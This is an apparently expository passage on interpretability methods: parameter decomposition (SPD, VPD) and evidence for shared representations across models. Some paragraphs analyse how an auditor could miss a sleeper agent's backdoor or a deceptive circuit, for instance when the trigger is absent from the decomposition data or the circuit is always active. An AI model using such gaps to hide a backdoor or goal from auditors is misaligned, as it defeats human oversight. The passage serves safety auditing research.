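APD was impractical for larger models. Each component has as many weights as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The results depended heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradients can also miss an important component. When an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to a component hardly affects the head, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing the component would have a large effect.

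### Smaller parts and random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents, each of which belongs to a single weight matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as with the three columns of W. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into larger components.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also replaces the gradient scores and the fixed k. It trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1 that limits how far anyone can switch the subcomponent off without changing the output. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

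m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays on. If g = 0, its strength can be anything from zero to full, and if g = 0.3, anything from 30% to full.

SPD has four losses. One trains the subcomponents to add up to the original weights. Two train the output to stay close to the original model's under random ablation, one across all matrices at once and the other in one matrix at a time. The last pushes every g towards zero, so that a subcomponent counts as important only if ablating it would change the output.

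In SPD, the output should stay the same for every combination of partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents, and random masks sample these combinations. Testing only the case where all of them are switched off can give the wrong answer. In the triangle, when all three features are active, their contributions cancel and the output is (0, 0, 0). Removing all three columns also gives (0, 0, 0), so all three would wrongly count as unimportant, even though removing only the third column changes the output to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

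Random masks also help rule out false decompositions that use too few subcomponents for each input. Suppose a layer passes two numbers on unchanged. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, one for each number. A false one could have many subcomponents pointing around a circle, with only the closest one marked as important for each input. It would then use one subcomponent per input instead of two, and a leftover part that is never important could make the weights add up. Random masks would soon expose the error by switching on subcomponents marked as unimportant. For the input (1, 0), switching on a neighbour at 45 degrees adds (0.5, 0.5), which makes the output (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

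SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two others that were difficult for APD to decompose. One of those two contained a layer like the one just described, and SPD found two subcomponents that were always active together. SPD could similarly decompose a model that rotated the circle of weekdays, since a rotation in a plane is the sum of two rank-one matrices. A transcoder would probably need separate latents for different days.

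### Searching for ablations that break the account

Random ablation turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Without an adversary in training, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. In response, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the most damaging masks during training. It has five losses:

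| Loss | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under masks chosen to do damage | Unimportant parts are removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The same, for typical combinations |
| Importance minimality | The total causal importance on each input | Few parts are needed at once |
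| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important on many inputs | Unrelated jobs go to separate parts |
| Remainder penalty | The gap between the weights and the sum of the parts | The parts account for the weights |

The frequency penalty is needed because one rank-one matrix can perform two unrelated functions. If a subcomponent is fully important on 500 tokens in a batch of 1,000, splitting it into two that are each fully important on 250 leaves the importance loss unchanged. But the frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's total importance s by log₂(1 + s), so the split lowers the frequency loss from about 4,480 to 3,990.

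Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They decomposed 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 were important at each token position.

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
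| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly masked | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 6.7% to 5.3%. By the measure in the last column, the model then does no better than it did after 12% of its training. The corresponding figure for OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4 was about 10%, even though that SAE replaced the activations at only one layer. However, the two models are too different for a close comparison.

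The adversarial results are less reassuring, because they show that some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts strongly affect the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimiser alter only these parts and measured how much the predictions changed, using KL divergence. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8.

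### What VPD found inside the model

Transcoders and SAEs have had trouble with attention layers, where one computation can be spread over several heads. VPD decomposes an attention matrix like any other. In the second layer, it found a pair of subcomponents that makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. One is in the query matrix and the other is in the key matrix, which produce the vectors that are compared to determine how much one token attends to another. Both subcomponents have substantial weights in more than one head. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

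Experiments with VPD also showed that small circuits can be unreliable. In one prompt, the letters u and v followed an opening angle bracket, and the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The researchers searched for a small circuit that could make this prediction alone and found one with 14 subcomponents. It failed completely when an adversary could partly restore the parts left out. A search that included an adversary found a circuit with 158 subcomponents.

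The larger circuit could also look misleadingly robust. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the researchers removed its subcomponents in the second layer's attention output, and it still gave the bracket a probability of nearly 1. Removing the same subcomponents from the full model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Passing a sufficiency test is therefore weak evidence of how the model works.

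How VPD compares with transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reconstruct activations layer by layer, when both used the same number of active parts, and this held for three ways of counting those parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage in this test. When the researchers trained transcoders on the output as well, the best ones did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for. In one such case, a transcoder raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

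Those transcoders did badly under other conditions. For some that had trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations, the increase in loss rose to between 2.9 and 3.5 when each layer instead received the output of the transcoders before it. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The transcoders had apparently adapted to a particular pattern of errors, whereas VPD's parts are pieces of the original weights. For someone who wants to know how the model works, VPD's stability matters more than the transcoders' best score.

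VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored very small importances. A language model was about equally good at spotting the one text in a set that didn't activate a given part or latent.

Giving VPD more capacity also didn't make it split its subcomponents into narrower ones. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one that gave 10,000) as capacity grew eightfold, while the number of transcoder latents rose with dictionary size. In a second test, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This is weaker evidence, because VPD's subcomponents vary more from run to run anyway, which leaves fewer chances for a double match.

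In a practical test, the researchers edited a single subcomponent by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, so a pragmatic researcher with enough examples would choose fine-tuning. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers call the task cherry-picked, since the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

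### Which assumptions remain

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition assumes less about a network's representations than other methods. Every combination of its parts is a set of weights that the original architecture could have, so the method can't introduce a new kind of computation. Features can lie on circles or other curves, as long as the weights that process them can be split up. This answers the objection that features need not be single directions.

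Parameter decomposition still assumes that mechanisms combine by adding their weights. Any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the substantive claim is that one of these sums separates the mechanisms. Braun and colleagues motivate this claim by saying that gradient descent etches mechanisms into the weights. That doesn't show that the mechanisms add, because although training adds a series of updates to the initial weights, a single update can change many mechanisms at once.

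A better argument appears in the comments on *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, the post that announced APD. One of the method's authors replies that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, but theoretical work suggests that a network can't hold more independent mechanisms than it has parameters. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, so thousands of mechanisms could fit without being forced to overlap as features do. This makes it plausible that a trained network's parameters are a sum of its mechanisms, but so far researchers have tested this mainly in toy models.

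*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a rival method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which looks for sparsely active directions in parameter space by reconstructing gradients instead of finding components that add up to the weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues further assume that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. They also treat the causal importances as trustworthy, although a transformer predicts them. From the sizes they report, that transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A transformer that large could in principle do much of the computation itself. To prevent this, the method requires that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, but it meets that requirement only approximately.

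### Mechanisms that are always needed, or never

In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter objected that the circuits most important for safety may not be sparse. A circuit that helps a deceptive character avoid being caught might rarely be active on ordinary text. But if that circuit caused seriously deceptive behaviour in a finished model, it could be active on many tokens.

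One of VPD's developers replied that the method can find parts that the model needs nearly all the time. The two members of the previous-token pair, for example, were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The developer conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every prompt. Circuits that differ somewhat in when they are active should be separable in theory, though perhaps not yet in practice.

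The reply shows that frequent use alone doesn't make the method fail. But an auditor would want to separate deception from whatever general planning it relies on, and the method provides little basis for separating them if they nearly always occur together. The auditor could look for inputs that require planning without deception, but would again need to know what to look for.

Mechanisms that the data never activate raise the opposite problem. If a sleeper agent's trigger is missing from the texts used for the decomposition, the weights behind the backdoor can be removed without changing the model's output on any of those texts, so no loss term favors giving them their own subcomponent. They might end up in the remainder, in an unused subcomponent, or mixed into a subcomponent that does something else. Deleting everything unused would remove the backdoor in the first two cases, without anyone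 having to understand it, but not in the third. The decomposition doesn't show which case applies.

VPD can leave a backup path off its list of important parts even when that path is active. In the small network where either of two paths, A or B, is enough, VPD can mark the weights for A as important and those for B as unimportant, because switching B on or off makes no difference while A stays on. It can equally well do the reverse, and in either case both paths are still in the weights.

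### Does another run find the same parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each part to its most similar counterpart in another run.

| What they compared | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions that parts read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that parts write to | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
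| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.81 |

The score for whole subcomponents is a strict measure because both the read and write directions have to match. Even so, agreement is modest, and ordinary transcoders are clearly more consistent. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the score only to 0.32.

They suggest that there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. If so, an auditor can't treat the parts found in one run as the only correct list of the model's mechanisms. Different lists might still support the same conclusions about what the model will do. The similarity scores don't test this because they compare the parts themselves rather than the predictions drawn from them.

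Grouping the subcomponents requires another choice, which is how to measure which ones belong together. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition fixed and changed only this measure. Mayner had predicted that grouping subcomponents by how they affect the output would recover known mechanisms best, but grouping them by whether they are important on the same inputs did better.

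How much adversarial testing to use is also unsettled. Suppose 100 unused parts each shift the score of some token by 0.05, half of them up and half down. They cancel when all are present, but an adversary that keeps only the upward ones shifts the score by 2.5. Similar cancellation makes typical interference between features smaller than the worst case. Requiring complete robustness would force the method to classify all 100 parts as important, so its explanation would no longer be short.

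VPD's evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same mask on every text in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest requiring robustness to ablations someone might realistically perform. This standard is close to the pragmatic researchers' position. It is reasonable for someone editing a model, but less useful to an auditor worried that an attacker will find an input on which supposedly irrelevant parts matter.

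### Description length as a principle

The developers of these methods are guided by the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the shortest. Braun and colleagues apply it to the mechanisms that a network uses on each input. Naming one part out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so naming the 205 that VPD uses on a typical token takes about 2,700 bits. The description is shorter when fewer parts are active and when those parts are simpler.

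How much simplicity should count against the number of parts is less clear. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents, the cost of using a group once is

log₂(k) + αr,

where k is the number of groups, r is the group's rank and α is a number that the researcher chooses. Take two subcomponents that the model uses equally often, with 10,000 groups in all. With α = 1, merging them shortens the description if one is important at least 13% of the time that the other is. With α = 20, they have to coincide about 75% of the time. Whether two pieces of a network count as one mechanism therefore depends on α, and the researchers say they didn't tune it carefully.

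A commenter on *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* questioned why a component's rank should count at all. In the argument for counting it, Bob runs the network and sends Alice a short message saying which components were active and how strongly. A component of rank five supposedly requires five numbers, one for each rank-one piece. But Alice needs only one number to know how active the whole component was, so it is unclear why Bob would send five. The author who replied called this part of the mathematics "still kind of unsatisfying" and was looking for a use Alice might have for the extra numbers.

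That question applies to the whole approach, because how long a description must be depends on what its reader wants to do with it. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation, including how parts interact in the network's nonlinear steps. Their method, VPD, shortens the description of the weights in use, which they call a proxy for that goal. Their circuits show which parts influence which others, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output. They arrived at the frequency penalty largely by trial and error, though they give an argument from information theory for its form.

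Description length therefore gives researchers a reason to prefer short accounts, but doesn't determine which language they should use to write them. Researchers who penalise complex alignment maps have the same problem, and here too a theory of simplicity bias might one day justify the choice.

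## Whether similar representations in different models support the assumptions

Two decompositions of a single network often disagree, so either one may reflect the researcher's tool rather than the network. If networks with different architectures, random seeds and training data learn similar representations, that is some reason to think the structure is real. This evidence is weaker when the models aren't independent, and most large models learn from overlapping parts of the internet. Researchers also usually examine both models with the same tool, which could itself produce some of the similarity.

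Researchers have reported three kinds of agreement, which support different conclusions:

- Similar distances: two models treat the same pairs of inputs as alike.
- Translation: some function turns one model's activations into another's.
- Matching features: individual latents in two models respond to the same inputs.

### Which inputs two models treat as alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind, that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper compares this model to Plato's ideal forms. It describes each network by its kernel, the table of dot products between the network's representations of every pair of inputs. To compare two networks, it finds each input's nearest neighbours in both and counts how many are the same.

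Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks also had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as close together matched the images a vision model represented as close together. But the score for this match reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a major difference.

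### What survives when researchers correct the scores

Some of this similarity is an artefact of model size, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures compare the whole table of dot products, and even unrelated representations score above zero on these measures, by an amount that grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

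To correct for both, they shuffle the captions so they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. The score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If that score is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, linear CKA, a common whole-table measure, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability, and afterwards the correlation was 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are.

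*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. For each model, it joins all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and it then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, this overlap also generally rises with ability. The measure is less global than it sounds, because the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the total.

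The agreement weakened and the trend flattened when You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to match. But their stricter settings are severe. In the middle one, a link whose relative length differs by 1% between the models counts as only 0.37 of a match.

The measured overlap also depends on the size of the dataset. With 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the data, and they may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions, and the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with another about the same make of car. The overlap among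 the nearest 1% remained stable, so the two models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

Overlap remained much higher between models trained on the same kind of data, at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. In a separate test, six language models from different families ranked the similarity of captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. For an auditor who wants to apply a finding about one language model to another, these results matter more than the disputed link between images and text.

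### The same distances with different directions

Even perfect agreement on dot products would not identify a model's features. Let each row of a matrix X be one input's activation, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects activations without changing their lengths or angles. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix,

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Suppose model B's activations are model A's rotated by 45 degrees:

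| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish poem | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| English contract | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Spanish contract | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In both models, the poem and the English contract have a dot product of 0, and each has a dot product of 1 with the Spanish contract. Any measure computed from these dot products will show perfect agreement between the models. But in model A, one neuron stands for "Spanish" and the other for "legal text", while in model B, the Spanish contract activates only one neuron and the other two texts each activate more than one. Someone who treated neurons as features would list different features for the two models.

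Rotation preserves sparse features. Model B still has a direction for "Spanish", (0.71, 0.71), and its activations are as sparse along the rotated directions as model A's are along the original ones. But the similarity score would also be perfect if model A had no sparse features. If model A's activations were spread evenly in every direction, no choice of directions would describe them more sparsely than another, and a rotated copy would still match them completely. A rotated copy would also completely match the weekday circle or the recurrent networks that store symbols by size.

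Researchers who look for sparse directions therefore need an extra assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) distinguishes work on alignment, which usually ignores differences such as rotation and scaling, from dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs), which also assumes that the shared representation is sparse.

Agreement up to rotation does support the narrower conclusion that evidence a feature is linear in one model is also evidence that it is linear in the other, because a linear probe that reads the feature in the first model can be rotated to read it in the second. But researchers still have to find that evidence in the first model. The conclusion also depends on distances matching, and the re-tests found much weaker evidence for matching distances than for shared neighbours.

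### Translating one model's representations into another's

A translator that converts one model's vectors into another's can provide stronger evidence of similar representations than a similarity score, because researchers can check its output one text at a time. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a translator, called vec2vec, for embedding models. They trained it on a million text vectors from each of two models, computed from different texts, so the training data never included both models' vectors for the same text.

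The translator maps both models' vectors into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that they misclassify. Additional losses penalize the translator when a vector translated there and back differs from the original, or when translation changes the dot products between the vectors of different texts. Removing any one of the main losses made the translator fail.

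Jha and colleagues tested whether a translated vector was closer to the right text's vector than to any other candidate's. These are the results for embedding models built on different base models:

| Test texts | Candidates | Right text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training texts | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Similar to the training texts, translated to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

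CLIP is a model trained on both images and text. With 8,192 candidates, guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time, so most of the poor results are still far better than chance. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs.

Three of the embedding models shared a base model, BERT. Their vectors were so compatible that the correct text ranked first at least 99% of the time without translation. Comparisons among these three therefore provide little evidence about whether separately developed models converge.

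Translation doesn't reveal a model's features either. The vec2vec translator is nonlinear, so a direction in one model may become a curve in another. Linear translators, such as *mini-vec2vec* (2025), avoid this problem. Koepke and colleagues describe work by Gupta and colleagues in which an orthogonal map, which is linear, was enough to translate between separately trained models of images and text. If a matrix T turns model B's activation y into model A's activation yT, a probe w for model A becomes the probe Tw for model B, because (yT)·w = y·(Tw). The new probe would have the same mistakes as the original, including any accidental pattern the original had learned.

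Model stitching tests whether a network can use activations translated from another network. As Huh and colleagues recount, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another, with a trained linear layer between them. If the joined model performs well, the later layers can use the early layers' output. However, the linear layer may perform some of the computation itself, as alignment maps can in tests of causal abstraction.

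### Matching individual SAE latents

Matching latents is more specific than comparing distances, because it concerns particular directions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different language models:

1. They ran the same texts through both models and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly.
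2. They removed pairs that mainly responded to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. In the main comparisons, this usually left about 20% of the pairs.
3. They tested whether the remaining latents' directions were arranged similarly in the two models, using measures that ignore rotation.

For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, a measure of how well linear maps can line up the two models' directions gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between directions, gave only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. Groups of latents for particular topics also matched. In one comparison of Pythia models, latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

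These models are not very independent. Each of the main comparisons was between models in the same family (Pythia, Gemma or Llama), partly because the method requires both models to split text into the same tokens. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, only 7% of pairs passed the filters, and their score was 0.3.

Both SAEs also have the same bias, so if two models each arrange the days of the week in a circle, both SAEs may split the circle into seven latents, one for each day. The two "Monday" latents would then match perfectly, even if neither model treats the days as separate features. The match would be good evidence that both models have the circle, but not that the SAEs had divided it correctly.

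Lan and colleagues ran a control for the tool's influence. They compared an SAE trained on Pythia-70M with one trained on a copy with mostly random weights, and found very little similarity. So using the same SAE method and text isn't enough to make any two networks match. But the shared method could still bias the comparison when both networks have learned something. Comparing two different random networks would be more informative, as would checking whether the matches remain when the two models are decomposed using methods with different assumptions.

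Low scores are also hard to interpret. SAEs that differed only in their random seed averaged just 0.376 on the same layers of Pythia-70M, although they had relatively little training.

### Does sparse structure explain the agreement?

The best case for connecting convergence to linearity and sparsity comes from Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They start from the usual sum of a few feature directions, but add noise and split each feature's value into two factors:

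h = z₁m₁a₁ + z₂m₂a₂ + … + noise,

where zᵢ is 1 if the input has attribute i and 0 otherwise, mᵢ is the strength that the model gives the attribute, and aᵢ is the attribute's direction. The list of attributes is the same for every model, while the strengths, directions and noise can differ.

This would explain the pattern in the re-tests. Two texts that share many attributes end up close together in any good model, so texts have the same neighbours across models, but the exact distances differ because they depend on the strengths.

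Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by training SAEs on 30 representations from language, text, image and image-text models. They then compared neighbours across models using both the original activations and the SAE latents. Overlap was usually higher with the latents, especially between models trained on different kinds of data. There would be little reason to expect this if the SAEs were only imposing arbitrary categories on each model.

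Still, the result doesn't prove linearity, the main assumption of their statistical model. Subtracting each model's average activation also increased the overlap for every pair of models. The SAEs may therefore help partly by removing components peculiar to one model, and the researchers also discarded latents active on more than 10% of inputs. A method that removed the same components without looking for sparse directions would be a useful comparison. The largest model they tested had about 4 billion parameters.

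### A fact to explain or a reason to reuse a tool

People who want a theory of learning can treat convergence as something for the theory to explain. Simon and colleagues include representations shared across models among the universal behaviours that call for explanation. Huh and colleagues offer a partial derivation. For some networks that learn which observations occur together, the best dot product between observations a and b is, up to a constant,

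log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If two events each occur in 1% of cases and occur together in 0.1%, their pointwise mutual information is log 10, or about 2.3. This number depends on the data, not the network, so different networks should converge on it. Images and text should also give the same numbers if each image corresponds to exactly one description and neither leaves anything out.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that this explains real models. The numbers may differ between datasets, and it is unclear how the result applies to language models. A network with a few thousand dimensions can also reproduce the numbers for billions of inputs only if they follow an unusually simple pattern. The rotation argument further implies that a theory that predicts only dot products would explain why models have similar representations, but not which directions their features use.

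For pragmatic researchers, convergence is a reason to expect that a tool built for one model will transfer to another. A developer with a good deception probe for one model could translate it for the next and test it, which might take less work than building a new probe. Jha and colleagues showed that translation can be useful without any theory of features. For some pairs of models, they recovered information about up to 80% of a sample of emails from translated vectors alone, so storing only the vectors does not necessarily keep the emails private.

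The results on medical records show that relying on transfer is risky. A developer who tested vec2vec only on texts like its training data would have seen a success rate of at least 82% and might not have expected it to fall as low as 1%. Convergence makes a transferred probe worth trying, but the developer still has to test it on the kinds of input that matter.

### What a match would leave out

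Convergence is least useful for showing that a list of safety-relevant features is complete. Comparing models reveals what they have in common, but a backdoor or hidden goal may exist in only one of them. The filters that Lan and colleagues used would probably discard a latent representing that backdoor or goal, because it would have no match in the other model. An auditor could search the unmatched latents instead, but these made up at least 70% of the total in most of Lan and colleagues' comparisons.

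Both SAEs could also miss a feature that the two models share, because they tend to leave out the same kinds of structure. Models' representations are least similar for rare inputs, which could include a sleeper agent's trigger. Bangachev and colleagues found that the overlap between language models and text-embedding models fell steadily as words became less common, consistent with an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word 100 times rarer has ten times the error.

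A match doesn't show that a label is right, either. Suppose latents in two models respond both to lies and to villains in fiction, because the two often occur together in the training text. The latents could match perfectly, and a researcher could label both latents "deception". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Something that responds to two things might represent one of them and respond to the other by mistake, or it might represent a category that includes both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't resolve this problem, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

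*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that different models' embeddings align but rejects the claim that they converge on reality. Models that learn from the same text can share its misleading associations. A researcher could test what the "deception" latents respond to by giving both models examples of honest villains and of lies told by ordinary people, then change the latents to see whether either model becomes more or less honest.
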